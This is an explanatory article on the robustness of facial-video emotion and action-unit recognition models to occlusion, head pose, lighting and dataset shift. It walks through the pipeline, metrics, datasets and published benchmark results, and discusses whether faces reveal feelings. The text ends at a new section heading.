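# Robustness of facial-video affect models to occlusion, misalignment, background clutter and lighting

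## What does a facial-video affect model do, step by step?

A facial-video affect model takes video of a face and estimates the person's expression, facial movements or state of mind. The output may be a word such as "happy", a list of the muscles at work, a pair of numbers for mood, or a pain score. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, lists driver monitoring, healthcare, online teaching, advertising and surveillance among the uses. Older systems relied on measures of texture and edges that engineers designed by hand. Over the past decade, deep neural networks, which learn what to measure from labelled examples, have replaced them.

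Much of the psychology behind these models comes from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. They proposed that people everywhere recognise a small set of basic emotions from the face (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust), and they later wrote the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered catalogue of visible facial movements. Most models still output these emotion categories, the numbered movements, or both.

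In laboratory recordings, the person faces the camera under even light. In recordings made elsewhere, which papers call "in the wild", people turn away, cover their mouths, sit in the dark and appear in the frame with others. The model processes these videos with a chain of separate programs, and an error early in the chain affects every program after it.

### One clip through the pipeline

A six-second phone clip of someone talking in a dark room holds 180 frames at 30 frames a second. A model that gives one answer per clip rarely processes them all. It takes a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, often 16, which here is about one in eleven. A half-second smile covers 15 frames, so only one or two of the sampled frames will catch it. If a hand crosses the mouth at that moment, the model receives no other frames that show the smile. The dark room also leads to a long exposure in the camera,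 which blurs movement in whichever frames are sampled.

A face detector, itself a neural network, then searches each frame and returns a box around every face it finds, with a confidence score. Dim light or a hand over the face can push that score below the threshold, and the system then finds no face in that frame. When a frame contains several faces, *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Expression Recognition* (Sun and Gao, 2026) keeps the largest. That is a sensible default, but if a friend leans in towards the phone and their face becomes the largest, the system records the friend's expression as the speaker's for those frames. Software that tracks each person from frame to frame can prevent this, but it adds another component that can fail.

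Many pipelines next locate landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program then aligns the face, using these points to rotate, scale and shift it until its features sit at standard positions. A landmark network usually outputs every point, even those that are hidden. If a hand covers the mouth, the network still estimates the positions of both mouth corners from the rest of the face. Heavy shadow on one side can also shift the estimated position of an eye corner. A misplaced point tilts or stretches the whole face during alignment.

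Sun and Gao crop the face more simply. They cut three squares centred on the detected box, at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 times its size. For a box 200 pixels wide, the squares measure 180, 240 and 300 pixels. If the centre of the face lies 100 pixels from the left edge of the frame, the largest square runs 50 pixels past the edge, and the program fills the gap with black. Clean training photographs seldom contain such black bars, so Sun and Gao add them to the borders of their training images. This is augmentation, which means altering training images so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. The largest square has another drawback at the kitchen table, since it takes in more of the wall, the lamp and anyone sitting close by.

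The cropped face goes into the backbone, the main network that turns an image into features, meaning a list of numbers that summarises it. Sun and Gao use DINOv2, which its makers pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, and which gives 1,024 numbers per crop. They average the numbers from the three crops:

f(t) = ⅓ [E(crop at 0.9) + E(crop at 1.2) + E(crop at 1.5)]

Here t is the frame and E is the backbone. This arithmetic does not separate face from non-face. The hand, the shadow and the second person's ear contribute to the same 1,024 numbers as the eyebrows, and the network can learn to give these distractions little weight only through training.

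The model must then combine frames. *Learning from Heterogeneity* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual families. Some networks encode each frame and pass the results in order to a second network with a memory. Others apply filters that span time as well as space, and transformers compute how much each frame should count in relation to the others. A simple cue for movement is the difference between neighbouring frames, x(t) − x(t−1). It responds to a lip corner rising, but also to a lamp coming on, which changes almost every pixel while the face stays still. Systems that label every frame often smooth the results to reduce the effect of a single bad frame. Sun and Gao do this and also add sound from a half-second window around each frame, using a learned gate to weight the picture and the audio. Audio can help when a hand hides the mouth, but it also includes the voice of any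 second speaker.

At the end, a classifier turns the features into one raw score per category and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k)), where s(c) is the score for category c and the sum runs over all categories. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model still divides 100% among the categories when a face is in near-darkness, unless the designers have added a way to decline. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes how emotion recognition software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, and any uncertainty about the painting could only have shown up as a more even split.

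### What comes out

Expression classes are the most common output. The usual seven are the six basic emotions plus neutral, and some datasets add contempt or "other". Some classes are harder to tell apart than others. Georgiou and colleagues point out that fear and surprise share much of the same facial configuration, so a little blur around the eyes and mouth can be enough to change the prediction from one to the other.

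Action units (AUs) are the numbered facial movements of the Facial Action Coding System. For example, AU12 pulls up the lip corners, as in a smile, and AU4 lowers the brows, as in a scowl. Several AUs can occur at once, so the model predicts separately whether each one is present or how intense it is. This makes the effect of a covering easier to trace than with classes, since a surgical mask, for example, hides AU12 but leaves AU4 visible.

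Valence measures how pleasant an emotional state is, and arousal measures how intense it is. Both are continuous and commonly range from −1 to 1. Contentment has high valence and low arousal, while panic has low valence and high arousal. A model can predict one accurately and the other poorly, which a single class label would not show.

Distress scores estimate pain, depression, stress or something similar, so they may be claims about a person's state rather than the expression on their face. Georgiou and colleagues distinguish facial expression recognition, which targets the displayed expression, from facial affect recognition, which targets a state that nobody can observe directly. The output format doesn't determine which one a model does, since a valence of −0.6 can mean "this face looks unhappy" or "this person is unhappy". A developer who trains a model on the first meaning and sells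 it for the second has changed the claim, even if the code is the same.

### WAR and UAR

Facial-expression datasets contain far more neutral and happy faces than fearful ones, so papers on video usually report two averages of recall, the share of a class's clips that the model labels correctly. Weighted average recall (WAR) weights each class by its number of clips, which makes it equal to overall accuracy. Unweighted average recall (UAR) weights all classes equally, however rare they are.

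Suppose a test set has 90 happy clips and 10 fearful ones.

| Model and condition | Happy clips correct (of 90) | Fearful clips correct (of 10) | WAR | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "happy" | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Real model, good light | 81 | 6 | 87% | 75% |
| Same model, dim light | 84 | 2 | 86% | 56.7% |

The first row shows why WAR alone is a poor guide, because a program that ignores the picture scores higher than the model. The last two rows matter more for robustness. In dim light, this hypothetical model gives its most common answer more often and misclassifies most of the fearful clips. WAR falls by one point and UAR by more than eighteen. A paper that reported only WAR could give an accurate figure and still make the model look stable in dim light.

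### The datasets

RAF-DB, the Real-world Affective Faces Database, contains still photographs of faces from the internet, with labels for basic expressions and for compounds such as "happily surprised". Many people labelled each picture.

AffectNet is a much larger set of web photographs, labeled with expression classes, valence and arousal. Developers often pretrain a backbone on both image sets before moving to video, as Sun and Gao do. Both sets contain only still images, so a model cannot learn from them how a face moves over time, for example that a frown was part of a sneeze.

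DFEW has over 16,000 clips from films, each with one label for its whole length. The lighting can be dark or strongly coloured, which makes the dataset useful for robustness work, but film crews lit the scenes carefully, and most of the faces are actors'.

FERV39k groups its 38,935 clips by scene type, so researchers can train a model on some scenes and test it on others. Cui and colleagues, who test on DFEW and FERV39k, warn that such video datasets draw on films, news and interviews that differ in visual style, resolution and compression. A model can come to depend on whichever style is most common in its training clips.

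Aff-Wild2 has labels for every video frame, and its expression task uses eight classes: the six basic emotions, neutral and "other". Sun and Gao describe its raw footage as full of unstable face positions, blur, covered faces, extreme angles and changing light. They report macro F1, which, like UAR, counts every class equally but also penalises false alarms; a perfect score is 1. Their system scored 0.537 on the official validation videos, an average of 0.512 when they rotated the training and validation data through five splits, and 0.391 on the challenge's test set. The spread across the five splits was only about 0.028, so chance in the choice of videos is unlikely to explain all of the drop from 0.512 to 0.391. These scores don't show whether new faces, new lighting or a different mix of expressions caused it.

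### Whose judgement the label records

For nearly all of this material, annotators labelled what the face seemed to show, without input from the person pictured. Georgiou and colleagues state that annotators assign the valence and arousal values in AffectNet and Aff-Wild2 from displayed behaviour, and that annotators disagree on ambiguous faces. The labels in DFEW are an even weaker guide to what the person felt, because a "sad" clip is one in which viewers thought an actor looked sad, and the actor may not have felt sad.

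The main alternative is self-report, such as a patient rating pain from 0 to 10 or a volunteer describing a feeling after watching a film. These labels come closer to the state itself, but people forget, understate and use the scale differently, and one rating may cover minutes of video in which the face changed many times. A model's predictions can therefore match observers' labels well but self-reports poorly on the same clips.

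The observer's label is enough for some purposes. In 2020, for example, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office with doors that opened when someone smiled, and the doors only had to detect the smile. Problems arise when a model infers amusement from a smile or anger from a scowl.

### How far a face reveals a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2019) is the fullest examination of that step. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues from rival camps of emotion research spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*. According to the review, people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the way they express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. On average, angry people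 scowl about 25% of the time, Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). The review also found that similar facial movements can express more than one emotion.

Given that figure, even a perfect scowl detector would miss most angry moments. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments and the person is angry in 100 of them. The detector catches the 25 angry moments with a scowl and misses the other 75. If the person also scowls in 10% of the remaining 900 moments, from concentration or bright sun, the detector fires another 90 times, and only 25 of its 115 detections (22%) are of anger. The 10% is invented. At 2%, the share would rise to 58%, but the detector would still miss the same 75 angry moments.

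Serious affect models arguably don't rely on the scowl alone to detect anger. Barrett herself told The Times that angry people move their faces in other meaningful ways, and a network might learn those too, but they vary between people and occasions. Even when professional actors portrayed 13 emotion categories in photographs, only fear, happiness and surprise showed moderately consistent facial movements. Viewers also judged the same photographs differently once they knew the scenario that went with them, and a crop of the face leaves that scenario out.

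In November 2026, Barrett returned to the question with an analysis of why machine learning has not settled the century-old argument over what the emotion categories are and whether each has its own facial expression. INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) credits the research to a team she led, and Northeastern Global News describes the choice as one between feelings that come in ready-made categories and emotions that the brain constructs to fit the moment. Some scientists had hoped that AI would settle the argument. There is reason to doubt that classifiers of the kind described here could, because their developers choose seven categories, annotators sort faces into them, and the network learns to imitate the sorting. A high score is evidence that the annotators sorted consistently, and it would look the same whether or not the categories exist in nature.

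Robustness to lighting can't fix a model that wrongly labels a frown as anger, because lighting doesn't cause that error. Say a woman who isn't angry frowns over a tax form, and we film her first under a bright lamp and then with the lamp off. A model that outputs "angry" both times passes the robustness test, even though both outputs are wrong.

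## How is robustness measured?

Filming a person twice with the same expression, once with a lamp on and once with it off, is close to an ideal test of robustness to lighting. If the model's output changes, the light is the likely cause. Few datasets contain such pairs, so most researchers instead select test images in which the face is already covered or turned, corrupt clean images with software, or train a model on one dataset and test it on another. Each of these methods compares two scores, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the condition being tested.

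| Design | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural subset | The model | The people, the mix of expressions, the picture quality, the reliability of the labels |
| Synthetic corruption | The model, the images, the labels | Nothing, but the damage is an imitation |
| Training on one dataset, testing on another | The network design | Recording conditions, people, mix of expressions and labelling habits, all at once |
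| Paired recordings | The model, the person, the behaviour | Very little, if both recordings run at the same moment |

### Drops and averages

The robustness drop is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy on damaged images:

D = A(clean) − A(damaged)

A model that falls from 92% to 84% and one that falls from 60% to 52% both lose eight points. The relative drop divides the loss by the starting score:

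R = [A(clean) − A(damaged)] / A(clean)

This gives 8.7% for the stronger model and 13.3% for the weaker one. When a test includes several kinds of damage, each at several strengths, researchers average over both:

A(cor) = (1/|C|) Σc (1/S) Σs A(c, s)

Here C is the set of kinds of damage, S is the number of strengths, and A(c, s) is the accuracy under damage c at strength s. The inner average is over strengths, so a kind of damage with ten strengths counts the same as one with three. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses these formulas to test face identification, where a model decides whether two pictures show the same person.

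A drop means little without the accuracy that remains. The program that always outputs "happy" has a drop of exactly zero under any mask.

### Faces that were already covered or turned

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Region Attention Networks for Pose and Occlusion Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, built natural Occlusion- and Pose- subsets of each of three datasets, AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus (small web pictures, each labeled by ten annotators). For the Occlusion- subsets, they labeled the test images by hand for four types of occlusion and included any image with at least one.

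For the Pose- versions, Wang and colleagues used the OpenFace toolbox to estimate each head's pitch (nodding up or down) and yaw (turning left or right), and kept the faces with either angle above 30 degrees. They also reported results for a harder group above 45 degrees. They ignored roll, the tilt of the head towards a shoulder, because alignment rotates the face upright.

| Dataset | Mask or glasses | Object at left or right | Object on upper face | Object on lower face | Pitch or yaw above 30° | Above 45° |
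|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERPlus | 184 | 213 | 70 | 138 | 1,171 | 634 |
| AffectNet | 288 | 128 | 84 | 183 | 1,949 | 985 |
| RAF-DB | 298 | 160 | 126 | 151 | 1,248 | 558 |

The categories are coarse. Masks and glasses share a category, the largest in AffectNet and RAF-DB, although clear glasses hide far less of an expression than a mask over the mouth. Nearly half of the 4,000 images in the AffectNet validation set show faces that count as turned away.

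Subtracting a model's score on covered faces from its score on the full set understates the difference between covered and uncovered faces, because the full set includes the covered ones. Wang and colleagues' plain baseline network, for example, scored 87.60% on all of FERPlus and 73.33% on its covered faces, a gap of 14 points. Its score on the 2,984 images outside the covered subset works out at about 90.5%, which makes the gap 17 points.

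On AffectNet, the baseline scored 50.32% on the full set and 49.48% on the covered faces, a gap of less than one point. Wang and colleagues also trained on AffectNet with extra copies of rare classes, and they don't state whether both figures come from the same training recipe. Even so, occlusion alone is unlikely to explain why the gap was 17 points on FERPlus and almost nothing on AffectNet. Some of the difference probably comes from the images. AffectNet's validation set has equal numbers of every expression, while FERPlus has many more happy and neutral faces than fearful ones. A model that is right only half the time also has less room to drop.

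The mix of expressions alone can produce a large accuracy gap between a test set and its subset of covered faces. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of happy faces and 50% of fearful faces, whether or not the faces are covered. It scores 90.5% on a test set with nine happy faces for every fearful one. If people cover their mouths more often when frightened, and half the covered subset is fearful, the model scores 72.5% on that subset. The 18-point gap is due entirely to the mix of expressions.

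Comparing the groups class by class removes this error. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) did so in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, which tested five expression models on pictures of children. Across the five models, accuracy was 69% on faces with closed mouths and 46% on faces with open mouths, a gap of 23 points. But surprise appeared in only one of the two groups. When they averaged over the six expressions that both groups shared, the gap was between 10 and 21 points, depending on the model, so the effect was real but the raw figure overstated it.

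Averaging by class does not correct for the possibility that covered faces are blurrier, further from the camera or in busier scenes. The labels are also partly guesses about what the hand was hiding, because the original annotators saw only the covered picture.

### Masks of increasing size

Adding the damage in software avoids most of this, because the same image appears with and without the mask and keeps the label it received when the face was clear. *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared nine expression models on the RAF-DB test images with artificial masks over 10%, 20% and 30% of the face. One was the paper's own model, ORSANet, which combines the image with landmarks and a map of facial regions. The drops below are calculated from the published accuracies, in percent.

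| Model | No mask | 10% masked | 30% masked | Drop from no mask to 30% | Relative drop | Drop from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientFace | 88.36 | 87.93 | 80.93 | 7.43 | 8.4% | 7.00 |
| Face2Exp | 88.54 | 88.12 | 80.77 | 7.77 | 8.8% | 7.35 |
| FDRL | 89.47 | 88.36 | 81.22 | 8.25 | 9.2% | 7.14 |
| ORSANet | 92.28 | 90.51 | 84.02 | 8.26 | 9.0% | 6.49 |
| EAC | 89.99 | 89.05 | 81.32 | 8.67 | 9.6% | 7.73 |
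| POSTER | 92.05 | 89.76 | 82.53 | 9.52 | 10.3% | 7.23 |
| CLIPER | 91.61 | 88.56 | 81.74 | 9.87 | 10.8% | 6.82 |
| CLEF | 91.46 | 89.14 | 81.58 | 9.88 | 10.8% | 7.56 |
| POSTER V2 | 92.21 | 89.52 | 82.16 | 10.05 | 10.9% | 7.36 |

Measured from the clean image, as is usual, ORSANet does not have the smallest drop as the mask grows, contrary to what Zhai and colleagues write. EfficientFace and Face2Exp lose less. FDRL also loses less, but only by a hundredth of a point, which is under one image in a test set of 3,068 and effectively a tie. On relative drop, ORSANet moves ahead of FDRL but stays behind EfficientFace and Face2Exp. The claim does hold if the drop is measured from the 10% mask, which may be what they meant. But that leaves out the loss caused by the 10% mask itself, which is 1.77 points for ORSANet and less than half a point each for EfficientFace and Face2Exp.

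ORSANet is the most accurate of the nine models at every mask size, so it is a better choice than EfficientFace for faces with masks of this kind. The drop in accuracy is relevant to a separate claim, that ORSANet's design protects it from occlusion. EfficientFace starts four points lower and finishes three points lower, so most of ORSANet's lead at 30% existed before masking. EfficientFace's small drop may also be partly due to its low starting accuracy. The images a weaker model gets right are probably the easier ones, which it is likely to still get right when they are masked.

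### Real hands, masks and extra faces

Zhai and colleagues criticise artificial masks as a poor imitation of real covering. A hand, unlike a black rectangle, resembles a face in colour and texture. The team therefore also tested the nine models, trained on the ordinary training set, on the naturally covered images in RAF-DB. ORSANet scored 87.75%, POSTER V2 87.02% and EfficientFace 85.39%, which are 4.53, 5.19 and 2.97 points below their full-set scores. EfficientFace again has the smallest gap, but the caution about comparing a subset with the full set applies here too.

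Their other test used a new dataset, Occlu-FER, with 6,838 training images and 880 validation images in eight expression classes. The images come from public datasets and the internet, and show partly covered faces or a second face intruding on the main one. Zhai and colleagues call it the first dataset designed for real occlusion, though Wang and colleagues had released test sets of covered faces six years earlier. Occlu-FER adds a training set. According to the project's page, *Occlu-FER Dataset*, access is limited to academics, who must apply from a university address.

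All nine models scored between 65.79% and 68.07% on Occlu-FER, with ORSANet first and CLIPER second at 67.61%. The best and worst models differ by 20 of the 880 images, and ORSANet leads CLIPER by four. The sampling margin for a score near 68% is about three points either way, so the ranking could easily change on another 880 images. The rarest class has only 37 validation images, so results for that class are even less certain.

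Occlu-FER also has no uncovered versions of its images, so it can be used to rank models on covered faces but not to measure how much occlusion lowers their scores. The difference between 92% on RAF-DB and 68% on Occlu-FER doesn't measure this either, because the two datasets have different images and different numbers of classes.

### Noise, blur and reversed rankings

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, tested several models on RAF-DB with random pixel noise at five strengths and blur at four. The models, all trained only on clean images, included APViT, POSTER, POSTER++ (also called POSTER V2) and EmoDC, their own classifier built from an image generator. The averages below, in percent, were calculated from their figures using the formula for average corrupted accuracy.

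| Model | Clean | Noise, mean of five strengths | Blur, mean of four strengths | Average corrupted accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 91.98 | 82.53 | 49.67 | 66.10 | 28.1% |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 73.94 | 82.40 | 78.17 | 15.1% |
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 67.82 | 82.00 | 74.91 | 18.8% |
| EmoDC | 90.12 | 86.97 | 79.96 | 83.47 | 7.4% |

On clean images, APViT, POSTER and POSTER++ are within a quarter of a point of each other, with POSTER++ first. At the strongest noise, the order reverses, and APViT scores 70.70%, POSTER 46.22% and POSTER++ 35.72%. Under blur, APViT is the worst by more than 30 points. Clean accuracy therefore gives a developer almost no basis for choosing between the models, and average accuracy across corruptions hides that APViT is accurate under noise but inaccurate under blur.

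The steps of a severity scale can also be uneven. POSTER's accuracy falls only from 78.68% to 78.10% between the two strongest blurs, probably because both use a window 15 pixels wide, which cuts off most of the extra blur.

The type of error can matter more than the number of errors. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) reports tests on a related task, detecting whether a driver's eyes are open. Mild noise made two small networks label every open eye as closed, while a third network kept a macro F1 of 0.97. A driver-monitoring system built on either of the first two networks would sound its alarm constantly.

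### The benchmark that affect models lack

OODFace is much broader than any of these tests. Kang and colleagues took three standard face-identity datasets and applied 20 kinds of image corruption in five groups: lighting and weather, sensor faults, movement, data processing, and occlusion. They also used generative models to make ten changes of appearance, such as age, head angle, glasses and expression. Each of the 30 conditions comes in five strengths, giving 150 versions of every test. They tested 19 open models and three commercial services on them.

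They conclude that clean accuracy predicts robustness to changes of appearance but not to image damage. Their averages on the main dataset support a weaker claim. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between clean and average corrupted accuracy is about 0.7, so models that are weak on clean images tend to be weak on damaged ones. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor, however, among models with similar clean scores. ArcFace and MobileNet score 99.50% and 99.40% on clean images but average 95.16% and 87.47% on damaged ones. TopoFR has one of the best clean scores, 99.78%, but averages only 92.49% on damaged images. POSTER++ showed the same pattern on expressions.

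Robustness scores also depend on how a study counts images in which the software finds no face. Under random pixel noise, Alibaba's commercial service rejected about 90% of the inputs and was right on 99.17% of the rest, but its accuracy was 9.95% when rejections counted as failures. The same choice arises in affect studies. Hallmen and colleagues scored LibreFace, one of their five models, only on the images in which it found a face, and they flag its result for that reason. This excluded 26 of 4,000 images, too few to matter much, but the excluded share could be large in a dark room.

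Affect models appear to have no equivalent of OODFace. Georgiou and colleagues list testing against common image corruptions as future work. Existing tests are narrower. The noise track of the *MER 2024* (2024) challenge uses only added sound and image blur, and *MERBench* (2024), a benchmark for emotion recognition from video, sound and text, includes one noisy subset. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested one model, which they had rebuilt from an interactive film installation, on images altered in several ways. Its accuracy fell to 54.89% under blur and stayed above 66% under every other alteration.

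OODFace can't be used unchanged for affect models either, because it treats a change of expression as a disturbance to ignore, while an affect model has to read the expression. This gap has legal consequences in Europe, where the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires such systems to be robust. Autischer and colleagues note that the detailed European standards were still incomplete in January 2026, so developers had to show robustness without an agreed test for it.

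### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three expression models on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. ExpW, short for Expressions in the Wild, is a set of 91,793 web pictures. Their results for POSTER++, as accuracy and macro F1, were:

| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
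|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| RAF-DB | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| ExpW | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.50 |

The version trained on RAF-DB scores 92% on RAF-DB but 49% on AffectNet, a drop of 43 points. The version trained on AffectNet scores only 67% on AffectNet, so about 25 of the 43 points reflect AffectNet being a harder test for this network, and about 18 come from training on a different dataset. Comparing models within a column is fairer because the test images stay the same.

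Comparing along a row can even show a gain in accuracy. The version trained on AffectNet rises from 67% on AffectNet to 75% on RAF-DB, while its macro F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.63. RAF-DB has many happy faces, which are easy to classify and raise the accuracy, but the model does worse on the rare expressions, which lowers the F1.

Better cameras and steadier light would not close all of the remaining gap. Jamróz and colleagues argue that the typical face for a given emotion differs between datasets because separate teams labelled them differently. They found that models trained on ExpW, which has many neutral labels, called too many AffectNet faces neutral. Hallmen and colleagues have more direct evidence. They froze each of their five models, retrained only the final layer on pictures of 108 children, and tested on 46 other children from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%.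 The features already held most of the information, but the models had drawn the boundaries between categories in the wrong places for these pictures. When they retrained the final layer on three collections of child faces and tested it on a fourth, two models improved by four or five points, one barely changed and two got worse.

*TAG* (2026), a vision-language model, shows a similar pattern. A further round of training on FERPlus added 10.49 points on FERPlus but only about half a point each on RAF-DB and AffectNet. Training on RAF-DB transferred somewhat better, adding 3.78 points on RAF-DB and between one and two points on each of the other two datasets.

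Ratings of valence suffer as well. Hallmen and colleagues measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

where x are the model's ratings and y the annotators'. It equals 1 for perfect agreement, and it falls if the ratings rise and fall together but sit too high or too low. A model called EmoNet scored 0.68 on AffectNet, the dataset it had trained on, and 0.22 on videos of children. That might look like a failure on children, but the researchers had included a control. On Aff-Wild2, which shows adults, EmoNet scored 0.21. Moving to a new dataset was enough to cause the loss, whatever the age of the faces.

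Some datasets don't share the same labels. RAVDESS and CREMA-D are both collections of acted expressions on video, but only RAVDESS has the labels "calm" and "surprise". *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports tests that leave "surprise" out of the scoring and either leave out "calm" or merge it with "neutral". Each choice gives a different score for the same predictions.

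### The same behaviour, recorded twice

Two synchronised cameras can film the same smile from the front and the side, so any change in a model's output comes from the angle. The effect of lighting is harder to isolate because the same smile can't be filmed under two lighting conditions at once, and people never repeat a smile exactly.

Paired recordings also allow a better measure than accuracy, the flip rate:

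F = (number of pairs with two different outputs) / (number of pairs)

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 clips with the lamp on and on 80 with it off, so its drop in accuracy is zero. If it got 10 clips right only with the lamp on and a different 10 right only with it off, at least 20 of its predictions changed, giving a flip rate of at least 20%. The flip rate needs no emotion labels, so it measures whether predictions stay the same when the lighting changes without assuming what the person felt.

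Synthetic corruption also produces pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, so anyone with the individual predictions could compute a flip rate. The ORSANet tables give only accuracy. The model's 8.26-point drop means that at least 253 of 3,068 predictions changed, and probably more, since some wrong answers will have become right or changed to other wrong answers.

One of the child datasets in Hallmen and colleagues' test comes close to paired recording. It contains portraits of the same children looking at the camera and looking away. Across 52 children, accuracy was six points higher with direct gaze, and the difference went in the same direction for all five models. Because the children are the same, differences between individuals can't explain the gap. The portraits were separate poses, though, so some children may have made a weaker expression the second time.

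*Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (2026) uses a dataset of volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets, recorded by an outside camera and by electrodes that measured the electrical activity of the upper-face muscles. The headset blocks the camera's view of the upper face, but the muscle signal still records what that part of the face was doing. Recognition from the camera alone was poor, even after pretraining on covered faces, and adding the muscle signal improved it. Models that combined the two came close to perfect scores in validation but did worse on people they had not trained on. The volunteers wore the headset throughout, so there is no video of the same moment with the face uncovered.

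## What happens when part of the face is covered?

Covering the mouth usually reduces a model's accuracy more than covering the eyes, although the order can change with the expression, the dataset and the model. A covering hides movements that the model needs and adds edges and textures that the model may treat as part of the face. It can also stop the software from finding the face, or shift the landmarks, before the affect model runs. Most accuracy figures combine these effects, but a few experiments help to separate them.

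### Lost evidence, false evidence and missed faces

*The impact of facemasks on emotion recognition, trust attribution and re-identification* describes an experiment in which three groups of about 40 people judged photographs of posed happy, sad, fearful and neutral faces. Median accuracy was 0.93 for bare faces, 0.93 for faces behind a transparent medical mask and 0.81 for faces behind an ordinary one. Masks did not measurably reduce accuracy when people could see the mouth through them.

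An object covering part of the face may affect a model's accuracy through its appearance as well as through what it hides. *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2018), a survey of older research, cites studies in which black and white patches gave different accuracies. Patches of the same size in the same place hide the same evidence, so the difference must come from the patches themselves.

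The survey's figures for glasses are consistent with this. One program used Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular angle and width. On JAFFE, a collection of 213 posed pictures of ten Japanese women, it scored 81.2% on bare faces and 80.3% with the eyes covered. With solid and clear artificial glasses, it scored 75.1% and 79.8%, presumably in that order. Solid glasses therefore lowered the score by about six points, while covering only the eyes lowered it by less than one. The glasses may have hidden more of the brows and cheeks, but Gabor filters would also respond to their outlines.

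Accuracy figures can leave out faces the software misses, as they did for LibreFace in Hallmen and colleagues' test. In *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time*, Castellano, De Carolis and Macchiarulo (2022) kept only the pictures in which their software could find landmarks. This removed 256 of the 3,589 test images (about 7%) in FER2013, a set of small greyscale pictures from the web.

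Toolkits can miss a larger share of faces in video than in still pictures. *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale* (Bishay, 2026) compared three toolkits on 7,805 videos from unconstrained settings, about 10.5 million frames. AFFDEX 2.0 and OpenFace 2.0 each found a face in about 95% of frames. LibreFace found one in 83%, leaving about 1.8 million frames without a reading. These figures cover every cause of failure, including darkness and turned heads. Bishay works for iMotions, which sells AFFDEX. LibreFace missed under 1% of the still pictures in Hallmen and colleagues' test, so a toolkit's detection rate on photographs is a poor guide to its rate on video.

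### Black masks over the eyes, nose and mouth

Most studies test only the final output, but Cheong, Jolly and colleagues (2023) tested each stage of *Py-Feat*, a free toolbox, made mainly for psychologists, that finds faces, places 68 landmarks, estimates head angle, detects action units and classifies expressions. They used the landmarks to place a black mask over the eyes, nose or mouth in standard test images, then ran every detector on the masked images. Each stage had its own test set: web photographs for faces and landmarks, films of people turning their heads for head angle, laboratory videos for action units and 500 AffectNet pictures for expressions.

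Face detection fell substantially, most of all when the mask covered the nose. The landmark and head-angle programs were fairly robust. But a landmark program that copes with a hidden nose is of little use if the detector has already rejected the face. The action-unit and expression detectors lost different outputs under each mask:

| Covered region | Action units that the detector found less well | Expressions that the classifier recognised less well |
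|---|---|---|
| Eyes | AU1 (inner brow up), AU2 (outer brow up), AU4 (brow down), AU5 (upper lid up), AU6 (cheek up), AU9 (nose wrinkle) | Anger, fear, sadness, surprise |
| Nose | AU4, AU9, AU17 (chin up), AU20 (lips stretched), AU26 (jaw drop) | Anger, disgust, fear, sadness |
| Mouth | AU4, AU12 (lip corners up), AU15 (lip corners down), AU20, AU25 (lips apart), AU26 | Disgust, happiness, neutral |

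Cheong and colleagues plot the scores for masked faces in charts, and in the text they list only which outputs fell. They also report that masks hurt the expression classifier more than the action-unit detector. On uncovered faces, the expression classifier had an F1 of 0.77 for happiness, 0.48 for fear and 0.55 on average. The action-unit detector scored 0.80 for AU25 but only 0.24 for AU20 and 0.25 for AU17. The scores for AU20 and AU17 were already low, so they had little room to fall, and their places in the table may be partly due to chance.

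Detection of AU4 (brow lowering) worsened under all three masks, including the one that covered only the mouth and left the brow visible. This is probably because the detector predicts each action unit from a compressed set of edge directions measured across the whole face, so a black patch over the mouth changes numbers that the AU4 classifier uses. A surgical mask could likewise disrupt AU4 detection, even though a person could still judge the brow easily.

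### Mouth or eyes?

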